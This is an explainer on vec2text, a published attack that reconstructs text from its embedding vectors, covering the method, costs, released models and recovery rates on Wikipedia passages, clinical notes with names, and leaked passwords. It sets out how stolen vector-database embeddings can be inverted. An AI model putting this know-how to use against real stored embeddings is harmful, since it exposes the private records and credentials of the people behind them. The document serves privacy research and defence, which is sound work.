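# Vec2text: recovering text from its embedding, and what this means for the privacy of vector databases

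## Text embeddings and the problem of inverting them

Vec2text is a method for reconstructing a text from its embedding, the list of numbers by which a search system represents that text. John X. Morris, Volodymyr Kuleshov, Vitaly Shmatikov and Alexander Rush developed it at Cornell University. In their 2023 paper, *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, they used it to recover 92% of 32-token texts without an error. Many companies keep embeddings of private documents with outside providers, often believing that the numbers reveal nothing about the text. Whether embeddings need the same protection as the text depends on how much of the text an outsider can recover, from which embeddings, and with what access.

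### From text to numbers

A language model works on tokens, which are common words or pieces of rarer ones, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. Thirty-two tokens are about 25 English words. An encoder is a neural network that turns a string of tokens into an embedding, a list of numbers whose length is the same whether the text has three words or a hundred. GTR-base, an open encoder from Google, produces 768 numbers, and OpenAI's commercial encoder, text-embedding-ada-002 (ada-002), produces 1,536. Vec2text was built to invert these two encoders.

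The encoder first represents each token as a list of numbers. Its layers mix these lists so that each comes to depend on the surrounding tokens, and the encoder typically averages them into a single embedding at the end. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (Song and Raghunathan, 2020) describes a common way to train such a network. Developers take pairs of sentences that occur together, such as a sentence and the one after it, and adjust the encoder until the two embeddings in a pair are more similar to each other than to the embeddings of random sentences. As a result, texts with related meanings have embeddings that are close together. The training objective does not explicitly require the encoder to preserve or hide the exact wording.

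The usual measure of resemblance is cosine similarity, which depends only on the directions in which two embeddings point:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products, and ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A value of 1 means a and b point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle.

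Suppose an encoder produced only three numbers per text. "The invoice is overdue" might get (0.8, 0.6, 0), "Nobody has paid the bill" (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "The tulips are out" (0, 0.6, 0.8). Each vector has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers. That gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the invoice and the bill, and 0.36 for the invoice and the tulips. The first two sentences share only the word "the", yet their embeddings are close. Real embeddings work the same way but have hundreds of numbers, none of which has a meaning a person could identify.

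### Why a company sends embeddings and keeps the text

A vector database stores embeddings, one for each document or chunk of a document. To search it, a program embeds the query with the same encoder and finds the nearest stored embeddings. Much of the demand for vector databases comes from retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches the passages closest to a user's question and adds them to a language model's prompt, so that the model can answer from documents that were not in its training data.

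Searching millions of embeddings quickly is a specialised job, and many firms outsource it to a hosted service, which does not need the documents themselves. In the setup Morris and colleagues describe, the data owner sends only embeddings, the service returns the index number of the best match, and the owner looks up the corresponding text on its own machines.

The code editor Cursor works in roughly this way. According to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, a user who chooses to index a codebase uploads it in small chunks, and Cursor computes the embeddings. The plain code then "ceases to exist after the life of the request", according to the same document, but the embeddings and some metadata may stay in Cursor's database. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), quoting the company's security page, adds that an outside provider, Turbopuffer, stored the embeddings, and that Cursor read the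 matching lines of code from the user's own computer when the user asked a question.

Accounts differ on how much protection this gives if someone breaks into the database or the provider itself snoops. Defra, a British government department, tells civil servants in its undated guidance *Cursor* that storing embeddings in place of source code ensures that the material "cannot be reversed to reveal original content". Cursor itself was more careful on the page that Willison quotes. It thought an attack on its embeddings would be "somewhat difficult", but conceded that an intruder could "learn things about the indexed codebases". Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, still found embeddings "widely assumed to be safe".

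### The inversion problem

Write φ for the encoder, x for the hidden text and e = φ(x) for its embedding. Embedding inversion means recovering x from e. Because an attacker can measure how close any guess comes, Morris and colleagues state the task as a search for the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the target:

x̂ = arg max over all texts x′ of cos(φ(x′), e)

If a guess reaches a similarity of exactly 1, the attacker can assume it is the original text, provided that different texts almost never share an embedding.

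In principle, one could invert an embedding by embedding every possible text and keeping the one whose embedding is closest to the target. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, roughly the size of GTR-base's, there are 32,000³², or about 10¹⁴⁴, strings of 32 tokens. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ strings a second would need about 10¹²⁶ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Each additional token multiplies the number of strings by 32,000.

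An embedding is large enough to hold the exact wording of a short text, so its size alone does not keep the text safe. Picking one token out of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so 32 tokens take about 480. Even fewer would do, since most strings of tokens are gibberish that an attacker can ignore. Morris points out in *Do text embeddings perfectly encode text?*, an explainer for a general audience in The Gradient, that 768 numbers at 32 bits each hold 24,576 bits. That is some fifty times more than the text needs. Systems do store numbers at this precision. The vec2text code repository gives 54 GB as the space for ada-002 embeddings of 8.8 million documents, which works out at 32 bits per number. The surplus shrinks as texts grow. By the same count, a GTR-base embedding runs out of room at around 1,640 tokens, and some encoders accept texts longer than that.

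This shows only that recovery is possible in principle. An encoder may not use all of its embedding's capacity. None of its steps can add information about the text, and some discard information, such as the common operation that sets every negative number to zero. Li, Xu and Song (2023) argue in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* that no attack can be a true inverse, because encoders pool the lists of numbers for many tokens into one, so different texts can have the same embedding. This must be true if texts can be any length, but for short texts it is an empirical question. Averaging alone does not erase word order, since each token's list already depends on the tokens around it, and Morris reports in The Gradient that his team never observed two texts with the same embedding in its experiments.

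Even a unique embedding might be useless to an attacker. A 512-bit cryptographic hash, a scrambled fingerprint of a file, also has room for 480 bits and would be different for nearly every 32-token text, yet nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it. *How Harvey Secures Embeddings at Scale* (Hussain, 2026), an account of security at the legal AI company Harvey, points out that cryptographers spent decades designing hashes to destroy structure, whereas encoders are meant to expose it. Changing one word of a text changes its hash beyond recognition but usually moves its embedding only a little, and the size and direction of the move carry information about the change. An attacker who guesses the wrong text can therefore use the embedding to measure how close the guess was, while a hash would show only that it was wrong.

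### What the attacker has

The attacker in the 2023 paper has one embedding, perhaps from a stolen database, and wants to recover the text behind it. The attacker knows which encoder produced the embedding and has black-box access to that encoder, meaning they can send in texts and see the resulting embeddings. They cannot access the encoder's weights or gradients (the derivatives that show how the output would change if the input changed). This restriction matters for a commercial encoder such as ada-002, which outsiders can use only over the internet.

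Black-box access also lets the attacker collect training data for an inversion model by embedding public text and storing each text with its embedding. Morris and colleagues calculate that embedding five million documents of 70 tokens each cost $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices.

"Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text" defends its set-up as realistic because so many practitioners rely on the same few large encoders that the right one is easy to guess and query. The set-up gives the attacker less information than a real thief would probably have, since a stolen database usually comes with metadata and thousands of related embeddings. Its stronger assumption is that the attacker has access to the encoder. The 2023 threat model does not cover a company that keeps its encoder private, though some later attacks need less access.

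### Scoring a reconstruction

Three measures of success recur in this literature. Take a made-up pair, counting each word as one token:

- True text: "Anna Patel saw the doctor in Leeds on Monday morning"
- Recovered text: "Anna Patel saw the doctor in York on Monday morning"

Exact match is the share of texts in a test set that an attack recovers without any error. A recovered text with one wrong word counts as a failure, just as nonsense would.

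Token F1 compares the two sets of tokens and ignores their order. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of recovered tokens that are in the true text) and recall (the share of true tokens recovered). Both are nine out of ten here, so token F1 is 90 on a scale of 0 to 100.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures matches between short word sequences. In the recovered text, 9 of the 10 single words also occur in the original, as do 7 of the 9 two-word sequences, 5 of the 8 three-word sequences and 3 of the 7 four-word sequences. BLEU is the geometric mean of these shares, with a penalty for output that is too short, and comes to about 66. One wrong word lowers the score this much because every sequence that contains it fails to match. Reversing the word order of the recovered sentence would leave token F1 at 90 but reduce BLEU to zero.

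None of the three scores accounts for which words are sensitive. If the attack had got "Leeds" right and "the" wrong, the scores would have been almost the same, but the harm to Anna Patel would have been greater.

### Inversion before vec2text

Song and Raghunathan tried to recover the words, but not their order, from embeddings of 100,000 sentences from novels. They left recovering exact sequences as an open problem. With full access to an encoder's weights, an attacker can use gradients to adjust a guess until its embedding matches the target. This worked moderately well on a small, older network (F1 of 57) but failed on BERT, a deep language model from Google (F1 below 1). They suggest that the upper layers of a deep model represent text so abstractly that the search drifts to synonyms and related words. When they instead matched an estimate of a lower layer's output, the F1 on BERT rose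 to 50.

The black-box attack did better. It used 200,000 other sentences from novels, along with their embeddings, to train a small network to predict the set of words in a sentence from its embedding, one word at a time. F1 ranged from 55 to 74 across four encoders. Training on Wikipedia instead lowered F1 by only two to five points, so an attacker does not need samples of the victim's kind of writing.

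Those scores make the attack look more effective than it is. When Li and colleagues re-ran it on chat messages and Wikipedia sentences, it recovered mostly stop words such as "the" and "to", and under 3% of the names and other named entities. Even a perfect set of words can leave the meaning unclear without their order, since "Alice", "likes" and "Bob" can make either "Alice likes Bob" or "Bob likes Alice".

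Li and colleagues' own attack generates whole sentences, using a decoder with the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The decoder is trained on pairs of embeddings and texts. It receives the embedding in place of the first token and then produces the text word by word. On the chat messages, which average about 12 words, the attack recovered roughly 40% of named entities and reached a BLEU between 16 and 23 depending on the encoder. To test how much a decoder could score by guessing likely sentences, they also tuned a GPT-2 model on the same chat data and gave it the first word and the preceding conversation, but no embedding. It reached a BLEU of 3, so most of what the attack recovered came from the embedding. The attack still tended to miss rare details. For example, for a question about the population of Fresno, it usually produced a question about the population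 of some city.

Morris and colleagues tested both earlier methods on GTR-base embeddings of 32-token Wikipedia passages. The word-set attack scored a token F1 of 51 and a BLEU of 0.3, while the single-pass decoder scored 47 and 1.0. Neither recovered any passage exactly. Possible reasons for the lower BLEU than in Li and colleagues' results include longer texts, more names and a different encoder. Neither method embeds its finished guess and compares the result with the target embedding. Vec2text relies on this check, which is possible with black-box access to the encoder.

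## How vec2text reconstructs a text

Vec2text combines two neural networks with a search. The first network, the base inverter, guesses the hidden text from its embedding alone. The second, the corrector, then rewrites the guess many times. Before each rewrite, the attacker runs the current guess through the encoder so that the corrector can use the difference between the resulting embedding and the hidden text's embedding.

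### The base inverter

Morris and colleagues built both networks from T5-base, an open language model from Google with about 220 million weights. T5 converts one sequence of tokens into another. Half of the network processes the whole input, and the other half generates the output one token at a time, based on the input and the tokens already generated.

T5 takes a sequence of vectors as its input, one per token, but an embedding is a single vector. A small extra network bridges the gap:

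EmbToSeq(e) = W₂ σ(W₁ e)

W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, and σ is a nonlinear function. Without σ, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. For a GTR-base embedding, the result is 12,288 numbers. Vec2text splits them into 16 vectors of 768 numbers, the size T5-base uses for each token, and T5 processes them as it would a 16-token sentence. In preliminary tests, using more than 16 vectors brought diminishing returns.

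To train the base inverter, the attacker embeds a large collection of texts, D, and adjusts the network's weights, θ, until the true texts are as probable as possible given their embeddings:

θ = arg max over θ′ of the average, for x in D, of log p(x | φ(x); θ′)

Searching through 10¹⁴⁴ strings is infeasible, so vec2text trains a network instead. Training is slow, but afterwards a single run of the network gives a guess at the text behind any new embedding.

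On 32-token Wikipedia passages embedded with GTR-base, these guesses reached a BLEU of 31.9, compared with 1.0 for Li and colleagues' decoder, which receives the embedding as a single token. No guess matched its passage exactly. Morris writes in The Gradient that the typical result has the right topic and some of the right words, usually in the wrong order. The guesses' embeddings are still close to the target embeddings, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91.

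An attacker could try to improve the result by generating many guesses and keeping the one whose embedding is closest to the target. Morris and colleagues found that this hardly helped. BLEU rose to 34.5, and 1% of passages were recovered exactly. When they drew the guesses at random from the more probable continuations, BLEU fell to 25.3. The right text was almost never among the guesses, so comparing embeddings could not find it.

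### The corrector

Write x⁽ᵗ⁾ for the hypothesis after t corrections and ê⁽ᵗ⁾ = φ(x⁽ᵗ⁾) for its embedding. The corrector is a second T5-base network, which gives a probability for each possible next version:

p(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ | e, x⁽ᵗ⁾, ê⁽ᵗ⁾)

Its input is one long sequence in four parts:

- the target embedding e, as 16 vectors
- the hypothesis's embedding ê⁽ᵗ⁾, as 16 vectors
- the difference e − ê⁽ᵗ⁾, as 16 vectors
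- the tokens of the hypothesis itself, one vector each

The three embedding parts each have their own EmbToSeq network with separate weights. With a 32-token hypothesis, the sequence is 80 vectors long.

The network could compute the difference from the other two embeddings, but supplying it is convenient. With the three-number encoder from earlier, suppose the hidden text is "The invoice is overdue", at (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the hypothesis is "Nobody has paid the bill", at (0.6, 0.8, 0). The cosine similarity of 0.96 shows only that the guess is close. The difference, (0.2, −0.2, 0), shows that a better guess needs a higher first number and a lower second one. A real embedding has hundreds of such numbers, and the corrector has learned from millions of examples which changes of wording tend to go with which shifts in the embedding.

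The difference between the target embedding and the embedding of the current guess is smallest late in the process, when it matters most. For embeddings of length 1, the difference has length √(2 − 2cos), where cos is their cosine similarity, so it falls from 0.55 at a similarity of 0.85 to 0.14 at 0.99. If the corrector didn't receive the difference as a separate input, it would have to find this small discrepancy by comparing two nearly identical embeddings.

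Vec2text needs no gradients from the encoder because the corrector has learned from examples, approximately, how changes in the text move the embedding. During an attack, it needs only ê⁽ᵗ⁾ from the encoder, which black-box access provides. Training the corrector does use gradients, but only with respect to the corrector's own weights. Morris calls the approach "learned optimization" in The Gradient.

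The attacker first runs the base inverter over the whole training collection and embeds every guess. The attacker then trains the corrector to produce the true text from the target embedding, the guess and the guess's embedding. Each training example is therefore a single correction, from the base inverter's guess straight to the true text.

During an attack, though, the corrector revises its own output dozens of times. Later guesses are closer to the target than a typical training guess, so it isn't obvious that this should work. Morris and colleagues found that the training guesses had an average similarity to the target of 0.924, with a wide spread. The corrector was therefore trained on some very good guesses as well as bad ones, which is probably why it keeps improving the text late in an attack.

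### Nabo Gass in four rounds

Morris and colleagues illustrate the process with a Wikipedia sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter and glass artist born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The hypotheses changed as follows:

| Round | Cosine similarity | Date of birth | Place of birth | Description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen, Germany | an artist |
| 2 | 0.99 | b. 18 August 1954 | Egeland, Germany | a German painter and glass artist |
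| 3 | 0.99 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen, Germany | a German painter and glass artist |
| 4 | 1.00 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen, Germany | a German painter and glass artist |

Round 1 is the base inverter's guess, so the corrector ran three times. The unusual name, the month and the country were already correct in that guess. Morris and colleagues found that their models could sometimes produce words that never occurred in the training texts, presumably by assembling them from familiar tokens.

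The first correction fixed the year and filled in the description, which raised the similarity from 0.85 to 0.99. The next one recovered the day and the town. The only remaining difference was the comma after "August", which is in the original but missing from round 3. Adding it brought the similarity to 1.00, so the comma evidently affects the GTR-base embedding.

The reconstructions in the second and third rows have the same similarity to two decimal places, yet one of them has the wrong birthday and town. At a similarity of 0.99, the gist is very likely right, but a reader without the original can't be sure that details such as dates and place names are correct.

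### Sequence-level beam search

In the simplest form of the attack, which Morris and colleagues call greedy, the corrector writes one new version of the text per round. On the Wikipedia passages, one correction raised BLEU from 31.9 to 50.7 and twenty raised it to 83.9, but thirty more added only 1.5 points.

Greedy correction can get stuck. In an example from the vec2text repository, the original sentence is "Jack Morris is a PhD student at Cornell Tech in New York City". After 20 greedy rounds, the reconstruction describes him as a student "in tech at Cornell University". It contains nearly all the right pieces, but putting them in order would mean changing several words together, and changing only some of them may bring the text no closer to the target.

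Ideally the method would consider every possible intermediate hypothesis and weight each by its probability:

p(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ | e) = Σ p(x⁽ᵗ⁾ | e) · p(x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ | e, x⁽ᵗ⁾, ê⁽ᵗ⁾), summed over all x⁽ᵗ⁾

Nobody can compute that sum, so vec2text approximates it with a few good hypotheses, using sequence-level beam search. With a beam width of b, the attacker keeps b whole-text hypotheses. The corrector writes b different corrections of each, giving up to b² candidates. The attacker embeds them, discards duplicates and keeps the b candidates closest to the target. The attacker accepts a new version only if it is closer than the one from the previous round. In the repository's example, a beam width of 4 was enough to recover the sentence about Jack Morris exactly.

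The search relies on embedding similarity being a good guide to wording. Morris and colleagues plotted embedding similarity against BLEU, a measure of word overlap, for 1,000 reconstructions. They found a strong correlation, and very few texts had a high similarity and a low BLEU.

After 50 rounds, beam search recovered 92.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly, compared with 40.6% for greedy search. BLEU rose less, from 85.4 to 97.3, because most of the greedy reconstructions were already nearly right and beam search corrected the last errors. Choosing the candidate whose embedding is closest to the target did little for the base inverter in the earlier test, but it is very effective once the candidates differ from the true text by only a word or two.

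A wider search requires more calls to the encoder. Morris and colleagues went up to a width of 8 and 50 rounds, which means embedding at most 64 texts per round, or 3,200 texts to recover one. At 32 tokens each, that is 102,400 tokens. OpenAI charged $0.10 per million tokens for ada-002 in 2023, and its *text-embedding-ada-002* page still lists that price, so the calls cost about one cent. Recovering a million short texts from stolen embeddings would cost about $10,000, or about $160 with greedy correction. An attacker can run GTR-base on their own computer, so there is no charge per call.

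According to the repository, the program must also hold all b² candidates in memory at once, so the graphics processor (GPU) will run out of memory if the width is too large. In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis, Li and colleagues (2025) tried widths from 1 to 32 and up to 128 rounds on the 32-token GTR-base model. Increasing either improved BLEU, but for an attacker short of time, adding rounds usually helped more than increasing the width.

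### What training costs

The attacker must train both networks anew for each encoder, although some later attacks avoid this. Morris and colleagues trained the GTR-base models on five million Wikipedia passages cut to 32 tokens. For ada-002, they used passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web texts for search engine research, and trained one version on passages of up to 32 tokens and another on passages of up to 128. They report that the slowest model took about two days to train on four Nvidia A6000 GPUs.

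The $35 estimate for embeddings covers only the training texts. The corrector also needs an embedding of each of the base inverter's guesses, which roughly doubles the cost. That is still cheap, and the attacker pays it only once, no matter how many embeddings they invert.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026) report more recent training times in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* They trained vec2text for three encoders on 8.8 million MS MARCO passages of up to 128 tokens, using five newer GPUs. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, a successor to ada-002, the base inverter took 13 hours to train and the corrector took 48. The base inverter's stored guesses filled 192 GB of disk. For GTR-base, the two took 4 and 28 hours.

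Those runs went through the data only twice, whereas Morris and colleagues state that they trained for 100 passes. That figure is hard to reconcile with the newer runs, because 100 passes over five million texts in two days would mean processing about 2,900 texts a second, and Elaasar and Lopes's GTR-base corrector processed 174, although on longer texts. The original training may have stopped early. A few days on a handful of GPUs is still enough to train a working attack, which is within reach of a small company or a university group.

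### Which parts do the work

Morris and colleagues trained a second corrector that receives the target embedding and the current hypothesis, but not the hypothesis's embedding, so it has no information about how close its last attempt came to the target. It improved a little and then stalled. After 50 greedy rounds it had recovered 4.2% of texts exactly, compared with 52.0% for the normal corrector. The normal corrector's first correction was also better.

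The 52.0% does not match the paper's main results, which give 40.6% for what appears to be the same set-up of 32-token passages and 50 greedy rounds. Seputis and colleagues got 59.1% using the published weights. They noticed that the original code refers to other trained versions that were never released. Those versions may have had more or less training, which could explain the differences. The figures from the feedback experiment are therefore best compared only with each other. A difference between versions might change a score by ten or twenty points, but it could hardly explain the gap between 4.2% and 52.0%.

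The base inverter's guess turns out to matter much less. In another experiment, Morris and colleagues replaced it with other starting texts and ran 20 rounds of correction:

| Starting text | Exact match |
|---|---|
| The base inverter's guess | 51.6% |
| Random tokens | 50.0% |
| The word "the", 32 times | 49.8% |
| An unrelated sentence about a motorcycle | 52.0% |

These results are practically the same. The corrector always receives the target embedding as input, so when the hypothesis is useless, it can generate a new guess from the embedding alone, much as the base inverter would. An attacker who already had a trained corrector could therefore do without the base inverter. Training a corrector in the usual way still requires one, because the base inverter's guesses are the training data.

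The experiments indicate that most of vec2text's success comes from repeated access to the encoder. An attacker who stole the embeddings and had a trained corrector, but could not embed new hypotheses, would be limited to roughly a single guess.

### The open code

The vec2text repository contains a Python library that lets users invert embeddings with a few lines of code, and scripts for training new models. By default the library makes one guess, and users have to request correction rounds and beam search. It can also invert embeddings that don't come from any text. For example, inverting the average of two sentences' embeddings produces a garbled mixture of both sentences.

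The team has published only some of the models behind the paper. The 128-token corrector for ada-002 is public, but Seputis and colleagues report that the 32-token one was never released, which makes part of the original results hard to check. The repository's instructions still list the GTR-base models as available on request, although the 32-token GTR-base corrector is now on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *gtr__nq__32__correct*, under Morris's account, jxm. An outside group, the Information Engineering Lab, has published another GTR-base corrector, *vec2text_gtr-base-st_corrector*, under a licence that permits commercial use. The vec2text project's page on Hugging Face has five more models, last updated between December 2024 and January 2025, for GTR-base and for encoders from the GTE, Nomic and SBERT families.

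Support for newer commercial encoders has come more slowly. An undated snapshot of the project's issue tracker, Ecosyste.ms' *jxmorris12/vec2text issues and pull requests*, shows a request for OpenAI's text-embedding-3 models still open after nine months. Elaasar and Lopes eventually added text-embedding-3-small themselves. They had to replace a fixed embedding length of 1,536 in two places and write code to query Mistral's and Google's encoders, but they kept the design of both networks and the training procedure unchanged. They have published their code but not the trained models.

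Hannibal046's *nanoV2T*, a compact version written from scratch for teaching, recovers 93.2% of 32-token passages exactly from GTR-base embeddings, slightly more than the original. It leaves special tokens, such as the end-of-text marker, out of the scoring, and saves time by stopping as soon as the similarity reaches 1. According to OpenTrain, a site that tracks research code, the original repository had last been updated on 27 December 2025 and had never had a numbered release as of June 2026.

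## How much text vec2text recovers

Vec2text recovers most short passages word for word, but its accuracy falls steeply as passages get longer. In 2023, Morris and colleagues ran three main tests, each on held-out passages from the models' training collection, with 50 rounds of correction and beam search. In 2025, Seputis and colleagues repeated the tests with the published models and 1,000 passages per test. The BLEU and token F1 scores below are from the 2023 tests.

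| Encoder and text | Average tokens | BLEU | Token F1 | Exact match, 2023 | Exact match, 2025 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base, Wikipedia | 32 | 97.3 | 99 | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| ada-002, MS MARCO web passages | 32 | 83.4 | 96 | 60.9% | 4.8% |
| ada-002, MS MARCO web passages | 81 | 55.0 | 84 | 8.0% | 8.1% |

Seputis and colleagues got 4.8% because the 32-token ada-002 model had not been released and they had to use the 128-token one. Where they had the right model, their results were almost the same as the original ones.

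The 92.0% for GTR-base and the 60.9% for ada-002 were measured on different texts, so the gap doesn't prove that ada-002 is harder to invert. Without beam search, vec2text exactly recovered 14.8% of the ada-002 passages at 32 tokens and 3.4% at 81 tokens.

### What length does to recovery

The two ada-002 tests used the same source of text, so comparing them shows the effect of length fairly directly. As length rose from 32 to 81 tokens, exact match fell from 60.9% to 8.0%, while token F1 fell only from 96 to 84.

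The drop is partly due to longer passages having more chances for an error. If vec2text gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it recovers a passage of n tokens exactly with probability pⁿ. A rate of 60.9% at 32 tokens implies that p is about 98.5%, which would give 28% at 81 tokens. The actual figure was 8.0%, so accuracy per token must have fallen as well. This estimate is rough because real errors cluster. If they were independent, almost no 81-token passage would be recovered exactly at a token F1 of 84.

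One likely reason for the lower accuracy is that each word has less influence on the embedding of a longer text. GTR-base averages its tokens' vectors, so one token supplies 1/32 of the average in a 32-token text and 1/128 in a 128-token text. The ada-002 results fit this explanation. The reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the target in both tests, but their BLEU score was 83.4 for the shorter passages and 55.0 for the longer ones. A close match between embeddings is therefore weaker evidence of correct wording when the text is long.

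At 15 bits per token, an ada-002 embedding could hold over 3,000 tokens, so lack of room is not the cause. In The Gradient, Morris leaves finding the actual limit to future work.

The length of the training texts also matters. Seputis and colleagues found that each model did best on passages about as long as its training limit, which was 32 tokens for the GTR-base model and 128 for the ada-002 one. Text beyond that limit can be lost. In an example in the vec2text repository, the GTR-base corrector is given the embedding of the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*. It gets as far as "the age of wisdom" correctly, then changes the age of foolishness to an epoch and stops two clauses early. The output is about 30 tokens long, so the corrector had probably reached its training limit.

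The 128-token ada-002 model's poor results on 32-token passages are harder to explain. BLEU was 40.8 after one correction and 37.9 after 50, so the later rounds didn't help. Seputis and colleagues suspect some adjustment made in training but have no clear explanation. Shortness alone can't be the problem, because the same model did extremely well on questions averaging 16 tokens. Perhaps it matters that a passage cut at 32 tokens usually stops mid-sentence, whereas most of the model's training passages were probably complete. An attacker who doesn't know the length of the hidden text could run several models and keep the result whose embedding is closest to the target.

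### Text unlike the training data

Stolen embeddings will often come from a different kind of text than the attacker's training data. To see how much this matters, Morris and colleagues tested vec2text on collections from BEIR, a benchmark for search systems. Their paper doesn't specify which model they used. Seputis and colleagues worked out from the project's logs that it was the 128-token ada-002 model, with a beam width of 8 and 50 rounds, and repeated nine of the tests. Seven of them are shown here:

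| Collection | Average tokens | BLEU, 2023 | BLEU, 2025 repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora questions | 16 | 95.5 | 95.1 |
| Signal1M (tweets) | 24 | 80.7 | 57.7 |
| MS MARCO (the training collection) | 72 | 59.6 | 58.1 |
| Climate-Fever (fact-checking) | 73 | 44.9 | 54.8 |
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 95 | 32.7 | 14.7 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 127 | 22.8 | 8.6 |
| TREC-News (news articles) | 128 | 14.5 | 7.9 |

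In 2023, vec2text recovered 66% of the Quora questions exactly. On the news articles, which the test evidently cut to 128 tokens, it scored a token F1 of 51.5 and a BLEU of 14.5. This means it got about half of the tokens right but recovered few longer phrases.

Length seems to matter more than familiarity. MS MARCO and Climate-Fever passages are about equally long, and Climate-Fever, the unfamiliar one, scored 15 points lower in 2023 but only 3 points lower in the repeat. Both differences are much smaller than the drop from the Quora questions to the news articles. Subject also makes some difference, since BLEU in 2023 ranged from 14.5 to 25.8 among collections averaging 127 or 128 tokens.

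The repeat produced much lower scores on five of the nine collections, and less than half the original BLEU on Natural Questions and BioASQ. Seputis and colleagues suggest that the original team's unreleased models may have trained for longer, and that sample size may have mattered, since the original samples ranged from 90 to 200 texts and the repeat always used 200. With 90 texts, an exact-match rate of 66% would have a 95% margin of error of about ten points either way. But chance should have raised about as many scores as it lowered, and only Climate-Fever rose noticeably, so differences between the models are the more likely cause. The 2025 figures are therefore a better estimate of what an attacker could recover with the released model.

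Morris and colleagues also found that, on text from scientific papers, vec2text was generally more accurate on words that were common in its training data. Brackets and dashes were an exception, since the models often got them wrong even though they were common in the training data. Punctuation mistakes lower the exact-match rate without reducing what an attacker learns, whereas mistakes in rare words are more likely to affect the details that make a document sensitive.

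### Names in clinical notes

Morris and colleagues tested whether vec2text could recover personal names from the embeddings of intensive care notes in the MIMIC-III database. The public release leaves out patients' names, so they used a version in which other researchers had filled the gaps with invented ones. They cut each note to 32 tokens, kept only notes containing at least one name, and embedded them with GTR-base.

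| Recovered | Base inverter alone | Vec2text |
|---|---|---|
| First names | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| Last names | 27.8% | 95.3% |
| Full names | 10.8% | 89.2% |
| Whole notes, exactly | 0% | 26.0% |

The corrector achieved this after training only on Wikipedia, whose prose is very different from a nurse's shorthand. Judging by the rates, when vec2text missed a full name, it usually got half of it right. In one note, "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson". The same reconstruction correctly described an infant on a breathing tube, but changed "orally intubated" to "intubated orally" and garbled the abbreviations around it.

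Vec2text recovered medical content less reliably than names. To compare the true and recovered notes, Morris and colleagues used a program that picks out clinical terms. Vec2text did best on general words for events, such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst on specific descriptions, such as "hypoxic" and "posterior". It could therefore reveal that a named person was in intensive care while getting the details of their condition wrong.

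There's no obvious reason why real names would be safer than invented ones, so the result is a serious warning for anyone who stores embeddings of short clinical notes. It is harder to apply to whole patient records, because a full note can run to hundreds of tokens and its embedding has to represent the name along with everything else. The test also doesn't measure how often a correct name came with a correct diagnosis. An attacker would have no list of true names to check against, although low similarity between the recovered text's embedding and the target embedding would suggest an error.

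### Passwords

A password on its own tests whether an embedding preserves exact characters, because it offers far fewer clues than a name, which usually appears in a sentence that makes some guesses more likely than others. Seputis and colleagues embedded passwords leaked from the web host 000Webhost in 2015, using 1,000 from each of three strength classes.

| Strength | Example | Average tokens | Exact match, ada-002 | Exact match, GTR-base |
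|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | mafia4 | 3.5 | 36% | 0% |
| Medium | huevos1998 | 4.6 | 22% | 0% |
| Hard | 5V7bWkzQxNAPVBzI | 11.2 | 4% | 0% |

The ada-002 model had not trained on passwords. The hard class includes both run-together words, such as "Nijiclanevolutionteam4", and random strings. The results don't show which kind made up the 4%.

The GTR-base model recovered some pieces of the easy passwords. Its token F1 on them was 37, about the same as the ada-002 model's, so its zeros do not mean that GTR-base embeddings hide passwords. Seputis and colleagues suggest that the model's smaller training set may explain the zeros. Another possible cause is that its training passages were all cut to 32 tokens, while the ada-002 model was trained on passages of many lengths.

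In practice, a password is more likely to appear in a longer document, such as an email or a configuration file. The experiment doesn't cover that case, and the results on longer texts suggest that recovering the password would be harder. A recovered password with one wrong character won't work for logging in, although it could still narrow down the guesses.

### Newer commercial encoders

Both encoders in the 2023 paper are now old. In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes published results for two commercial ones, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, with GTR-base for comparison. They tested 800 texts of each of five kinds, all between 60 and 80 characters long, or about a dozen words. The exact-match rates were:

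| Text | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related prompts | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General prompts | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased general prompts | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The attack behind these rates was much weaker than the one in 2023, so the lower rates don't show that embeddings have become safer. Elaasar and Lopes allowed at most five rounds of correction and used no beam search, whereas greedy correction in 2023 took twenty rounds to recover 40.2% of passages exactly. With GTR-base, the same encoder in both studies, the rate on Wikipedia text fell from 92.0% to 9.0%.

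Elaasar and Lopes also made fewer passes through the training data and used web passages of up to 128 tokens, whereas the 2023 GTR-base model was trained on Wikipedia passages of exactly the length used in the test. However, they counted a match even if the capitalization or surrounding spaces were wrong, which makes their rates somewhat higher than a strict comparison would.

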